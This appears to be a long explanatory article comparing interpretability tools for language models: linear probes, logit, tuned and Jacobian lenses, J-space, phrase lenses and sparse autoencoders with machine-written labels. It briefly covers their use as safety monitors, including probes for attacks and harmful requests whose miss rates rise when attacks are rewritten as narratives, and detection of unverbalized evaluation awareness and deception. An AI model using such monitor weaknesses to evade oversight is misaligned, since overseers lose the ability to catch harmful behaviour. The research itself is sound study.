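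A probe might also just classify the text using little compute, without adding any information about the model's internal state. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes testing this directly by comparing monitors that use the visible text, the activations, or both. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that activations do add something. Their probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Some of the gain could come from using a more capable model, since the probe reads Claude Sonnet 4. As Ma and Rui's couplets showed, such results also don't establish that the model uses the information.

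The labels also build somebody's judgement into the probe. Cunningham and colleagues took their labels from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, so their probe learned to reproduce that classifier's idea of harm, including any consistent mistakes. Sometimes company policy sets the boundary between labels. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 blocked users from looking for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards for the later Claude Opus 5 allow this but still block the same search in compiled programs. There is no reason to expect a model to have a natural direction for that distinction.

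Probes often do much worse on text that differs from their training examples, whether in length or in other ways. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as narratives, the share that the preferred Gemini probe missed rose from 8.6% to 42%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 8.6% to 21%. Directions built from a few contrasting prompts can be especially fragile. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one such direction for detecting a model's awareness of being tested had an AUC of 0.93 on one benchmark but did worse than chance on another.

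A probe trained on one model may not work on another, because the new model's activations follow different patterns, so OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) tries to avoid this retraining by translating each model's activations into a shared space, where probes trained on some models can run unchanged on another.

A probe covers every token but only one concept, and better training can't change that. At the line break in the carrot couplet, a probe for cyberattacks would correctly return a low score and reveal nothing about "rabbit". Adding a second probe takes almost no extra compute, but somebody has to think of a property to probe for and find examples of it.

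The examples are easier to get for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as a tendency to flatter the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains an automated procedure that needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The procedure generates responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtracts the mean activation of the second group from that of the first. Researchers can then track how far new activations point along the vector, or subtract some of the vector from the activations to suppress the trait. One group extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, which give ten readings per activation, all on traits that psychologists had already named.

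## Lenses that turn activations into word lists

A lens scores an activation against every token in the model's vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and returns the highest-scoring tokens as a list, whereas a linear probe tests for one chosen property. A lens needs no labelled examples because the model already has a vector for each token. These vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix W, which the model multiplies by the final residual stream in its last step to get its prediction.

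In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied this last step to activations from earlier layers. The method is known as the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax( W norm(h) )

Here h is the activation, norm is the model's own final rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. This works fairly well in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a layer may store a concept along any direction that suits later computation, and only the last layers have to line up with W. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lower layers give words like "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after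 layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the changing directions with a learned map for each layer. Training adjusts each map until its output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens does this so well that it tends to skip the model's intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. The top word was "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Mars" appeared at some layers, but lower down the list.

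### The averaged Jacobian

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their own tool, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. It relies on cause and effect instead of prediction. If one entry of an activation changes by a tiny amount, the final residual stream changes slightly at the same token position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix that records such effects. The number in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final residual stream per unit of change in entry j of the activation. The lens uses an average,

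J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

taken over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. This gives one fixed matrix for each layer ℓ. To read an activation from that layer, the lens multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's last step:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax( W norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves every activation unchanged.

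A toy example with two words and no normalisation shows how the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can differ. Let the word vectors be cat = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1), let the activation be h = (1, 0), and let J have the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The logit lens compares h with the word vectors directly, so "cat" scores 1, "dog" scores 0, and the lens returns "cat". The Jacobian lens first computes Jh = (0×1 − 1×0, 1×1 + 0×0) = (0, 1), so "cat" scores 0, "dog" scores 1, and the lens returns "dog". The later layers rotate activations by a quarter turn, so the direction that means "cat" at the end of the model means "dog" at this layer.

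Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts separates a concept's general effect on the model's output from its effect on one prompt. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a stronger representation of "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would link the spider direction to "8". But most texts that mention spiders don't ask about legs, and the common effect of a stronger representation across these texts is to make the word "spider" more likely.

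The average also covers later positions because a model often retrieves information well before it needs it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked him to write. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model recalls basketball at the word "Jordan", before it reaches "plays the sport of". At that point, "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next token but fairly likely to appear soon. Gurnee and colleagues report similar results for versions of the lens that ignore later positions, but Nanda, looking at the same tests, attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to the later positions.

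A regression can also produce a matrix that maps activations to outputs, but it picks up any correlation between the two. Suppose that one entry of an activation is high whenever a text is about spiders, and that the model gets "eight" from an earlier token without using that entry. A regression would find that the entry predicts "eight". The Jacobian would have a zero there, because changing the entry would not affect the output. In an idealised case the two methods agree. If the activation x has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the output g(x) depends on nothing else, then

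average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side contains the coefficients of the best linear regression. This result is called Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a version of it to relate the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and works out how the two differ when activations aren't Gaussian.

### Recovering steps the model leaves unsaid

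Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each prompt with a known intermediate concept, such as Mars, that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. A lens succeeds if the concept is among its top k words at any layer, and the overall score combines the success rates across a range of k. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but larger for foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the couplets, where the next token at the chosen position is a line break.

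On Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" enters the Jacobian lens's list at layer 21 and tops it from layer 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything relevant. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two lenses on Minerva-7B, looking for words that the model represents internally but doesn't output. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the lenses disagreed only four times, each time in the Jacobian lens's favour. In the first 35%, the disagreements split six to four, which is consistent with noise.

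The ranking reverses when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's next token, with the tuned lens best and the Jacobian lens worst. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they didn't design the Jacobian lens to anticipate the output. This partly explains the result of *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), in which the logit lens predicted the next token better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to explain this way. However, these models are very small, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

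The same post shows how a lens can score well without being informative. When its author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each matrix, the Jacobian lens appeared to win at seven of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top word was always one of the same nine tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well by predicting them regardless of the activation.

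### Swapping a spider for an ant

Each row of the matrix W J(ℓ) is a direction in activation space associated with one token. Researchers can therefore use the lens to edit an activation as well as to read it. To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues put their directions side by side in a matrix V and compute how much of each the activation contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then swap the two numbers in c to get c′ and update the activation:

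h → h + V(c′ − c)

The part of the activation outside these two directions stays the same. In the toy case, the direction for "dog" is (1, 0) and the direction for "cat" is (0, −1). The activation (1, 0) contains 1 of "dog" and 0 of "cat", so the swap turns it into (0, −1), which the lens reads as "cat".

Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction in the question about legs changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. When the test was repeated on 50 two-step factual prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the objection that the spider direction already contains some of the direction for "8", so that the swap just replaces one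 answer with another. If it did, both swaps should work at the same layers.

The researchers also tried the method on a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the word list included "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The planned rhyme had influenced the word before it, much as "rabbit" did in the carrot couplet, and the researchers found this without an attribution graph.

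The swaps are less reliable when the model uses one concept for many purposes. Swapping France for China changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may represent small numbers in a form that doesn't match the directions for the number tokens.

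A word can also be in the list without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage, even though "Spanish" was in the lists for both tasks. The model can also use information that the lists leave out. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at roughly the right point, which requires some kind of character count, but the lists contained no numbers. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was.

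### A tenth of the variance

The lens gives every token a score, so a ranked list doesn't show how much of the activation the top words account for. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues rebuild activations from a few token directions, usually no more than 25, using only positive weights. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. The best reconstruction never explains more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explain, which makes it a very poor summary by the standard of FVE.

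That small share has an outsized effect on what the model says. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into its J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%. On two-step questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space.

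Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a limited store of information that many brain processes can use. Some theories identify this store with conscious access, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a store of this kind, but has no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

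A word can rank high in the list without belonging to the J-space. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compares a concept's rank in the list with its weight in the sparse reconstruction and finds a correlation of only 0.24. The weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. The strong results for the J-space therefore don't automatically apply to every word near the top of a list.

### Cost and an independent replication

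Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the residual stream. Each pass computes derivatives back through the layers. For a model with 5,000 entries, 1,000 prompts would need five million passes, but far fewer prompts are enough in practice. Gurnee and colleagues' lens beat both older lenses with as few as 10 prompts, and Nanda considers 10 prompts of 128 tokens workable even for frontier models. Nanda's team fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on four prompts in about an hour, using eight H200 chips. Training a transcoder takes thousands of chip-hours even for a far smaller model.

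Once the matrices exist, reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication before the model's usual last step. Tracking a single word takes as little compute as running a linear probe, because it only requires comparing the activation with one direction. Readers can try the lens on open models in a public viewer, Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts and new test questions suited to the model. The tests with foreign-language prompts and misspelled words worked, both for reading concepts and for changing the output. Nanda also counts the test on passages that evoke an unnamed concept as a success despite its poor scores, because it accepted only one word as correct and related words ranked highly. The tests on couplets and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the set-up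 had mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The results on two-step factual questions are the hardest to interpret. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answers, but swapping the answers directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related in a simple way. If so, changing "France" might shift the answer without the model taking two steps. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of layers makes this unlikely for Claude, but the Qwen experiment doesn't rule it out. Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. The evidence that the lens finds unspoken concepts carries over to Qwen, but the evidence that it finds the steps in a chain of reasoning is so far much stronger for Claude.

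### Noise and missing structure

Even in the middle layers, some of the top words make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether they are noise or concepts that no single token names. Nanda expects many false positives and would like to see data on how common they are. He therefore recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them. In alignment evaluations, for example, the lists have included words such as "fake" when nothing similar appeared in the model's output. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* found that lens scores only modestly predicted a trained sign of evaluation awareness, with a median AUC of 0.531 for Anthropic's choice of words and 0.717 for a longer list.

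A list also doesn't show how its words relate or how the model arrived at them, so in Nanda's terms the lens finds a model's variables but not its algorithms. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or eight spiders.

A preliminary finding from the Qwen experiments may be an exception. For ambiguous sentences, the lists contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", as if the model were representing an operation it was about to carry out. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it was less likely to recognise puns. For example, the steered model responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising eggs as a breakfast food.

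In roughly the first third of a model, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether early layers lack concepts the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them. In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) suspected that errors build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers. Their version treats certain quantities, including the divisors in normalisation, as constants in the backward pass. On the word "sushi" in "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens only at layer 14. The R-lens did no better than the Jacobian lens on the smallest models they tested, but its advantage grew with model size.

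At least some of the early noise therefore comes from the Jacobian lens itself. Because the R-lens does not use the true derivatives, separate evidence is needed that its directions affect the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested this on 30 two-step questions by removing the direction for the intermediate concept. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction.

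### From tokens to phrases

The Jacobian lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", and "black hole" at best as "black", which could equally be the start of "black coffee". Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. For their template lens, they took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word without using it. If μ(w) is the average activation at the end of the passages for word w, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, the direction for the word is

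t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. By Stein's lemma, this would approximate the Jacobian lens under ideal conditions. The template lens recovers long words about as well as short ones, whereas the Jacobian lens gets much worse as the number of tokens grows. Swapping the directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and somebody has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

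The oracle lens is not limited to a fixed vocabulary. One model proposes short phrases for an activation, and a second model converts each phrase into a direction. Training rewards the first model when a positive combination of these directions comes close to the activation. On a piece of faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which correctly identifies the bug. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the lens explained an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that evens out the variance across directions.

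Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, present the Concept Lens, an alternative that needs less compute. It takes likely first tokens, such as "black", from an existing lens and has the model complete them into candidate phrases with the original prompt in context. It then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris, and derives a direction for the phrase from the activations on that sentence. Finally, it ranks the phrases and ordinary tokens together by how well they match the activation under study.

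On 2,400 prompts and five open models, the Concept Lens placed the intended phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. The template lens reached only 21.7%, largely because its word list contained just 25.7% of the phrases. When Gong and colleagues gave both methods the right phrase as a candidate, the Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens ranked it in the top ten 80–99% of the time, depending on the model, and the template lens did so 68–81% of the time.

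The Concept Lens uses the prompt to generate its candidates, so it could find the phrase by text inversion. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly in 89.9% of cases. But the ranking depends on the activation. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed and substituted an activation from a different prompt, the ranking shifted towards the phrase that fitted that prompt. Swapping the derived directions also replaced the original answer with the expected new one among the model's top ten in 16–59% of trials, compared with 1–10% for the template lens.

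Preparing the Concept Lens for Qwen3.6-27B took 0.1 hours on an A100 chip, given an existing lens. Gong and colleagues estimate that a template lens takes 20–30 such hours plus $1,500–$2,000 for generated text, and that an oracle lens takes 2,000–4,000 hours for a single layer. The success rates are hard to interpret in absolute terms because a model might reach "event horizon" without ever representing "black hole", in which case a lens that didn't find "black hole" would be correct.

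## Sparse autoencoders with machine-written labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the terms it uses to describe an activation, whereas probes and most lenses use terms chosen in advance: one property, the model's tokens or a list of phrases. Training produces a large dictionary of features, and the activation on any given token is roughly the sum of a few of them. The features come without names, so researchers have a language model write a label for each one. Anyone can then look up which labelled features are active on a token.

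An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds the features back together:

a = σ( E h + b )

ĥ = D a + c

Here h is the activation and ĥ its reconstruction. Each entry of a is the activity of one feature, the matching column of D is that feature's direction, and b and c are learned constants. The function σ sets most entries of a to zero. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has entries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a set of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the activations have 5,120 entries and each dictionary has about 82,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active on a token.

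Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty S(a) for using many features:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(a)

An older choice for S(a) is the sum of the activities. Penalising this sum makes most activities zero, but it also shrinks the rest, because a smaller activity always lowers the penalty. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the number of active features and uses JumpReLU, the threshold function from circuit tracing. The number of active features changes in jumps, so training needs an approximate gradient to adjust the thresholds. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK, which keeps the k largest activities and sets the others to zero.

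Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features: "city" with direction (1, 0), "Texas" with direction (0, 1) and "Dallas" with direction (0.6, 0.8). On the word "Dallas" the activation is (1.2, 1.7). The SAE could rebuild it exactly from 1.2 of "city" and 1.7 of "Texas". Or it could use 2.08 of "Dallas" alone, which gives (1.248, 1.664) and a squared error of 0.0036. If the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 for each active feature, it is 0.2 for the exact description and about 0.104 for the approximate one, so training favours "Dallas" alone.

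### Writing and testing a label

Automated labelling started with neurons. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL (Feldhus and Kopf, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, 2025). Only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in a test of how well they predicted the neuron's activity. SAE features are easier to describe, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source procedure for labelling them in bulk (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024).

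They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens and list how strongly the feature activated on each one. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then reads the passages and writes a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.

To test the label, a second language model has to predict the feature's activity from the label alone. Researchers use three main versions of this test:

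- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activities.
- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the passages come with some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on the tokens that really activate the feature.

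Paulo and colleagues ran detection and fuzzing on 100 passages that activate each feature, spread evenly from its weakest responses to its strongest, and 100 that don't. Guessing therefore scores 0.5. Typical labels scored about 0.75 on both tests, while labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51. When people rated 81 of the labels against example passages, their ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

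The same label can score very differently on detection and fuzzing. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B is active on words like "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because…". Its label, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right kind of word when it was marked, but almost any sentence contains such a verb, and the label doesn't specify which sentences activate the feature.

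### The "buffer" feature

The choice of passages matters a great deal. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues first gave the labelling model only the passages that activated it most strongly. The resulting label was the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, as in physical barriers, chemistry and computing. This label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

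They then sampled passages from the feature's whole range of activity. The new label kept buffers, zones and cushions but added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. It scored 0.95 and 0.93. The first label described the strongest examples well but missed weaker ones that share little with them except the letters "buff". Someone using it to examine a text about vampires would conclude that the model was representing a protective barrier. A test that used only the strongest passages would not have exposed the mistake.

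Sampling from the whole range gives better labels on average, but it can obscure the pattern. Another feature responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers. The labelling model identified this correctly when it was shown only the strongest passages, and its label scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When it was shown passages from the whole range, it gave a vague description of tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, little better than guessing.

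EleutherAI, the research group behind the procedure, described in a July 2024 post how a label can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many false cases as well as every real one, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "won't". Random passages rarely contain "stop", so testing on them seldom reveals that a label is too broad. When EleutherAI asked a model to write new sentences from the labels, for a significant fraction of labels the sentences did not activate the feature.

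Some features are hard to label from the text that activates them but can be labelled by their effect on the model's output. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it follow no obvious pattern. Paulo and colleagues label such features by amplifying them and describing how the model's writing changes. Features with poor fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better than others when labelled this way, so some features that seem meaningless under the usual procedure are just hard to describe from their inputs.

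### Where a concept can get lost

Information can disappear at several points between the activation and the label, and researchers need a separate test for each. Reconstruction error is the easiest to isolate. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained two linear probes to detect harmful requests, one on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and the other on an SAE's reconstructions of those activations. The second probe's AUC was 0.002 lower than the first's on held-out requests similar to the training data, but 0.048 lower on requests from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The reconstructions had therefore lost information relevant to harmful intent, which a test on familiar data alone would barely have shown.

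An SAE's reconstruction can preserve a concept even when no single feature represents it. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests with the single best feature, but it could not separate even the training examples. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports the same pattern outside language. A linear probe could predict errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUC of 0.925, but no individual SAE feature passed the tests for that property.

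Such gaps are partly due to the training text, as with the dictionaries that lacked a refusal feature until researchers trained them on chats. The sparsity setting, which controls how many features are active at a time, also matters, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 features active at a time, but only 23.4% with 50.

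A dictionary can also divide concepts awkwardly. A larger dictionary may split one concept into several narrower features, so that no single feature covers it. Absorption is harder to notice. In the toy example above, the "city" feature does not activate on the word "Dallas", even though the activation contains the city direction, because the "Dallas" feature has absorbed that direction. Used as a detector, the "city" feature would work on most cities and fail on a few for no visible reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore point out that an inactive feature does not prove the information is absent. On the outputs of attention layers, the dictionaries that He and colleagues trained with 65,000 features preserved the model's predictions less reliably than those with 16,000, and they suspect that splitting and absorption explain the difference.

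The opposite problem is a feature that merges several concepts. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studied transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B and grouped the texts that activate each feature by the earlier components that caused the activation. Features had an average of 1.05 groups in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7. Some of those groups may be variants of one concept, since the grouping also picks up parts of larger circuits, but a single short label is unlikely to cover all of them well.

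Finally, a label can be less specific than the feature it describes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features labelled by human experts, whose labels are probably at least as careful as machine-written ones. Many features shared a label with others. The labels carried only 62% of the information needed to tell the features apart in Gemma 2 2B, and 81% in the much smaller Pythia 70M. The experts had added notes to 70 features, and more than half of those notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "sometimes".

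A good average score for a dictionary's labels can hide all of this. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features each detect one pair of words, while a few unintelligible features do nearly all the reconstruction. Its average label score would be very high, but most of the features active on a typical token would be unintelligible. They therefore recommend weighting each label's score by how often its feature is active. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs for language models with random weights sometimes get label scores similar to those for trained models. A high score shows that a label predicts when the feature is active, which can be true even if the model has learned nothing.

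### SAEs against linear probes

The experiment on harmful requests was part of a larger test of whether SAEs are useful in practice. Smith and colleagues expected a probe built from a few features to do better than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar data, because a handful of meaningful features should capture mainly the concept and not accidental differences between the examples. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

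In March 2025 they published results that were the opposite of what they had expected. The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes using about 20 SAE features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it.

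One task with one model would be weak evidence, and Smith and colleagues say they would not have changed direction because of it alone. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, with a boundary that depends on who writes the labels, so even a perfect dictionary might have no feature for it. But other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares SAE probes with standard classifiers on a wide range of datasets. The SAE probes did better on some, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Apollo Research also found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did.

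SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. When they looked at which features best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, one of the best was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. This made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, since a linear probe trained on the original data might have learned to detect question marks. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can also find such flaws, for example running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages on which it scores highest.

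Later work has explained some of the disagreement between studies but has not reversed the overall result. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that one favourable study compared SAE classifiers, which can combine information from a whole text, with a baseline that read only the last token. Giving the baseline a way to combine tokens removes much of the advantage. For steering, they cite a test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, and the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3, though the two used different layers. The question is still open. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, reports that a benchmark called AxBench found that simple baselines steer better than SAEs, and that a response followed with the opposite claim in its title.

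Better SAEs could narrow the gap. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changes the encoder so that its comparison of an activation with each feature depends on direction and not length. On Qwen3-8B, this left reconstruction almost unchanged but raised the accuracy of the best single feature on eight classification tasks from 0.67 to 0.81. Chanin estimates that differences above about 0.035 on a similar test are unlikely to be noise, so the improvement is probably real.

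All these comparisons used concepts that researchers had chosen in advance, which is where a linear probe is strongest. An SAE can also reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, as it did with the question marks. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by two of the researchers behind *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also leaves open the possibility that some future form of SAE could have a distinct advantage, even if current ones don't.

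### New dictionaries, and labels from weights

Developers have continued to release SAEs. Google DeepMind followed its Gemma Scope collection with Gemma Scope 2. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, and He and colleagues have trained SAEs for three instruction-following Qwen3 models. Many uses of these SAEs don't require a label for every feature. For example, to find refusal features, He and colleagues wrote one harmful request with a refusal and looked for the features that were active most often and most strongly on the refusal.

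The Qwen team uses SAEs to improve models. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by their activity on the faulty answer and found a strongly active one for Chinese. When they suppressed it, the model answered in English. This shows how quickly a feature list can help find the cause of a fault, although this fault was visible in the output and its cause was easy to guess.

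Other researchers have tried to label features without collecting any text. A feature's encoder direction determines what activates it, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each direction with the model's own word vectors:

tokens that activate feature i: W(in) e(i)

tokens that feature i promotes: W(out) norm( d(i) )

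Here e(i) and d(i) are the encoder and decoder directions, and W(in) and W(out) hold the vectors the model uses to read and write tokens. The second formula is the logit lens applied to a feature. If the top ten tokens are closely related, such as "frozen", "ice" and "freezer", they can serve as a label.

About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models had a coherent group of promoted tokens. That share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples, but the tokens reflect what the features do. In 88–100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, removing one of these features changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without a coherent group did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers had many features tied to input tokens and almost none tied to output tokens, while the late layers had the reverse pattern.

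WeightLens, one of the two methods in *Circuit Insights*, first picks as candidates the input tokens whose vectors match a feature's encoder direction far better than the rest do. It then looks for features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens from their labels to the candidates. Finally, it checks each candidate by running it through the model, and keeps only those that activate the feature. The label is the list of remaining tokens, optionally with the tokens the feature promotes, so WeightLens doesn't need a language model to write or interpret anything.

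WeightLens labelled 59% of features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. Its labels specified what activates a feature about as well as text-based labels did, or better. But the features were active on other things more often than the labels implied, probably because many of them depend on context. WeightLens is built for transcoders and doesn't work directly on SAEs. It also can't make up for the weaknesses of text-based labelling, because the features it fails to label tend to have poor text-based labels too.

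### The price of a labelled dictionary

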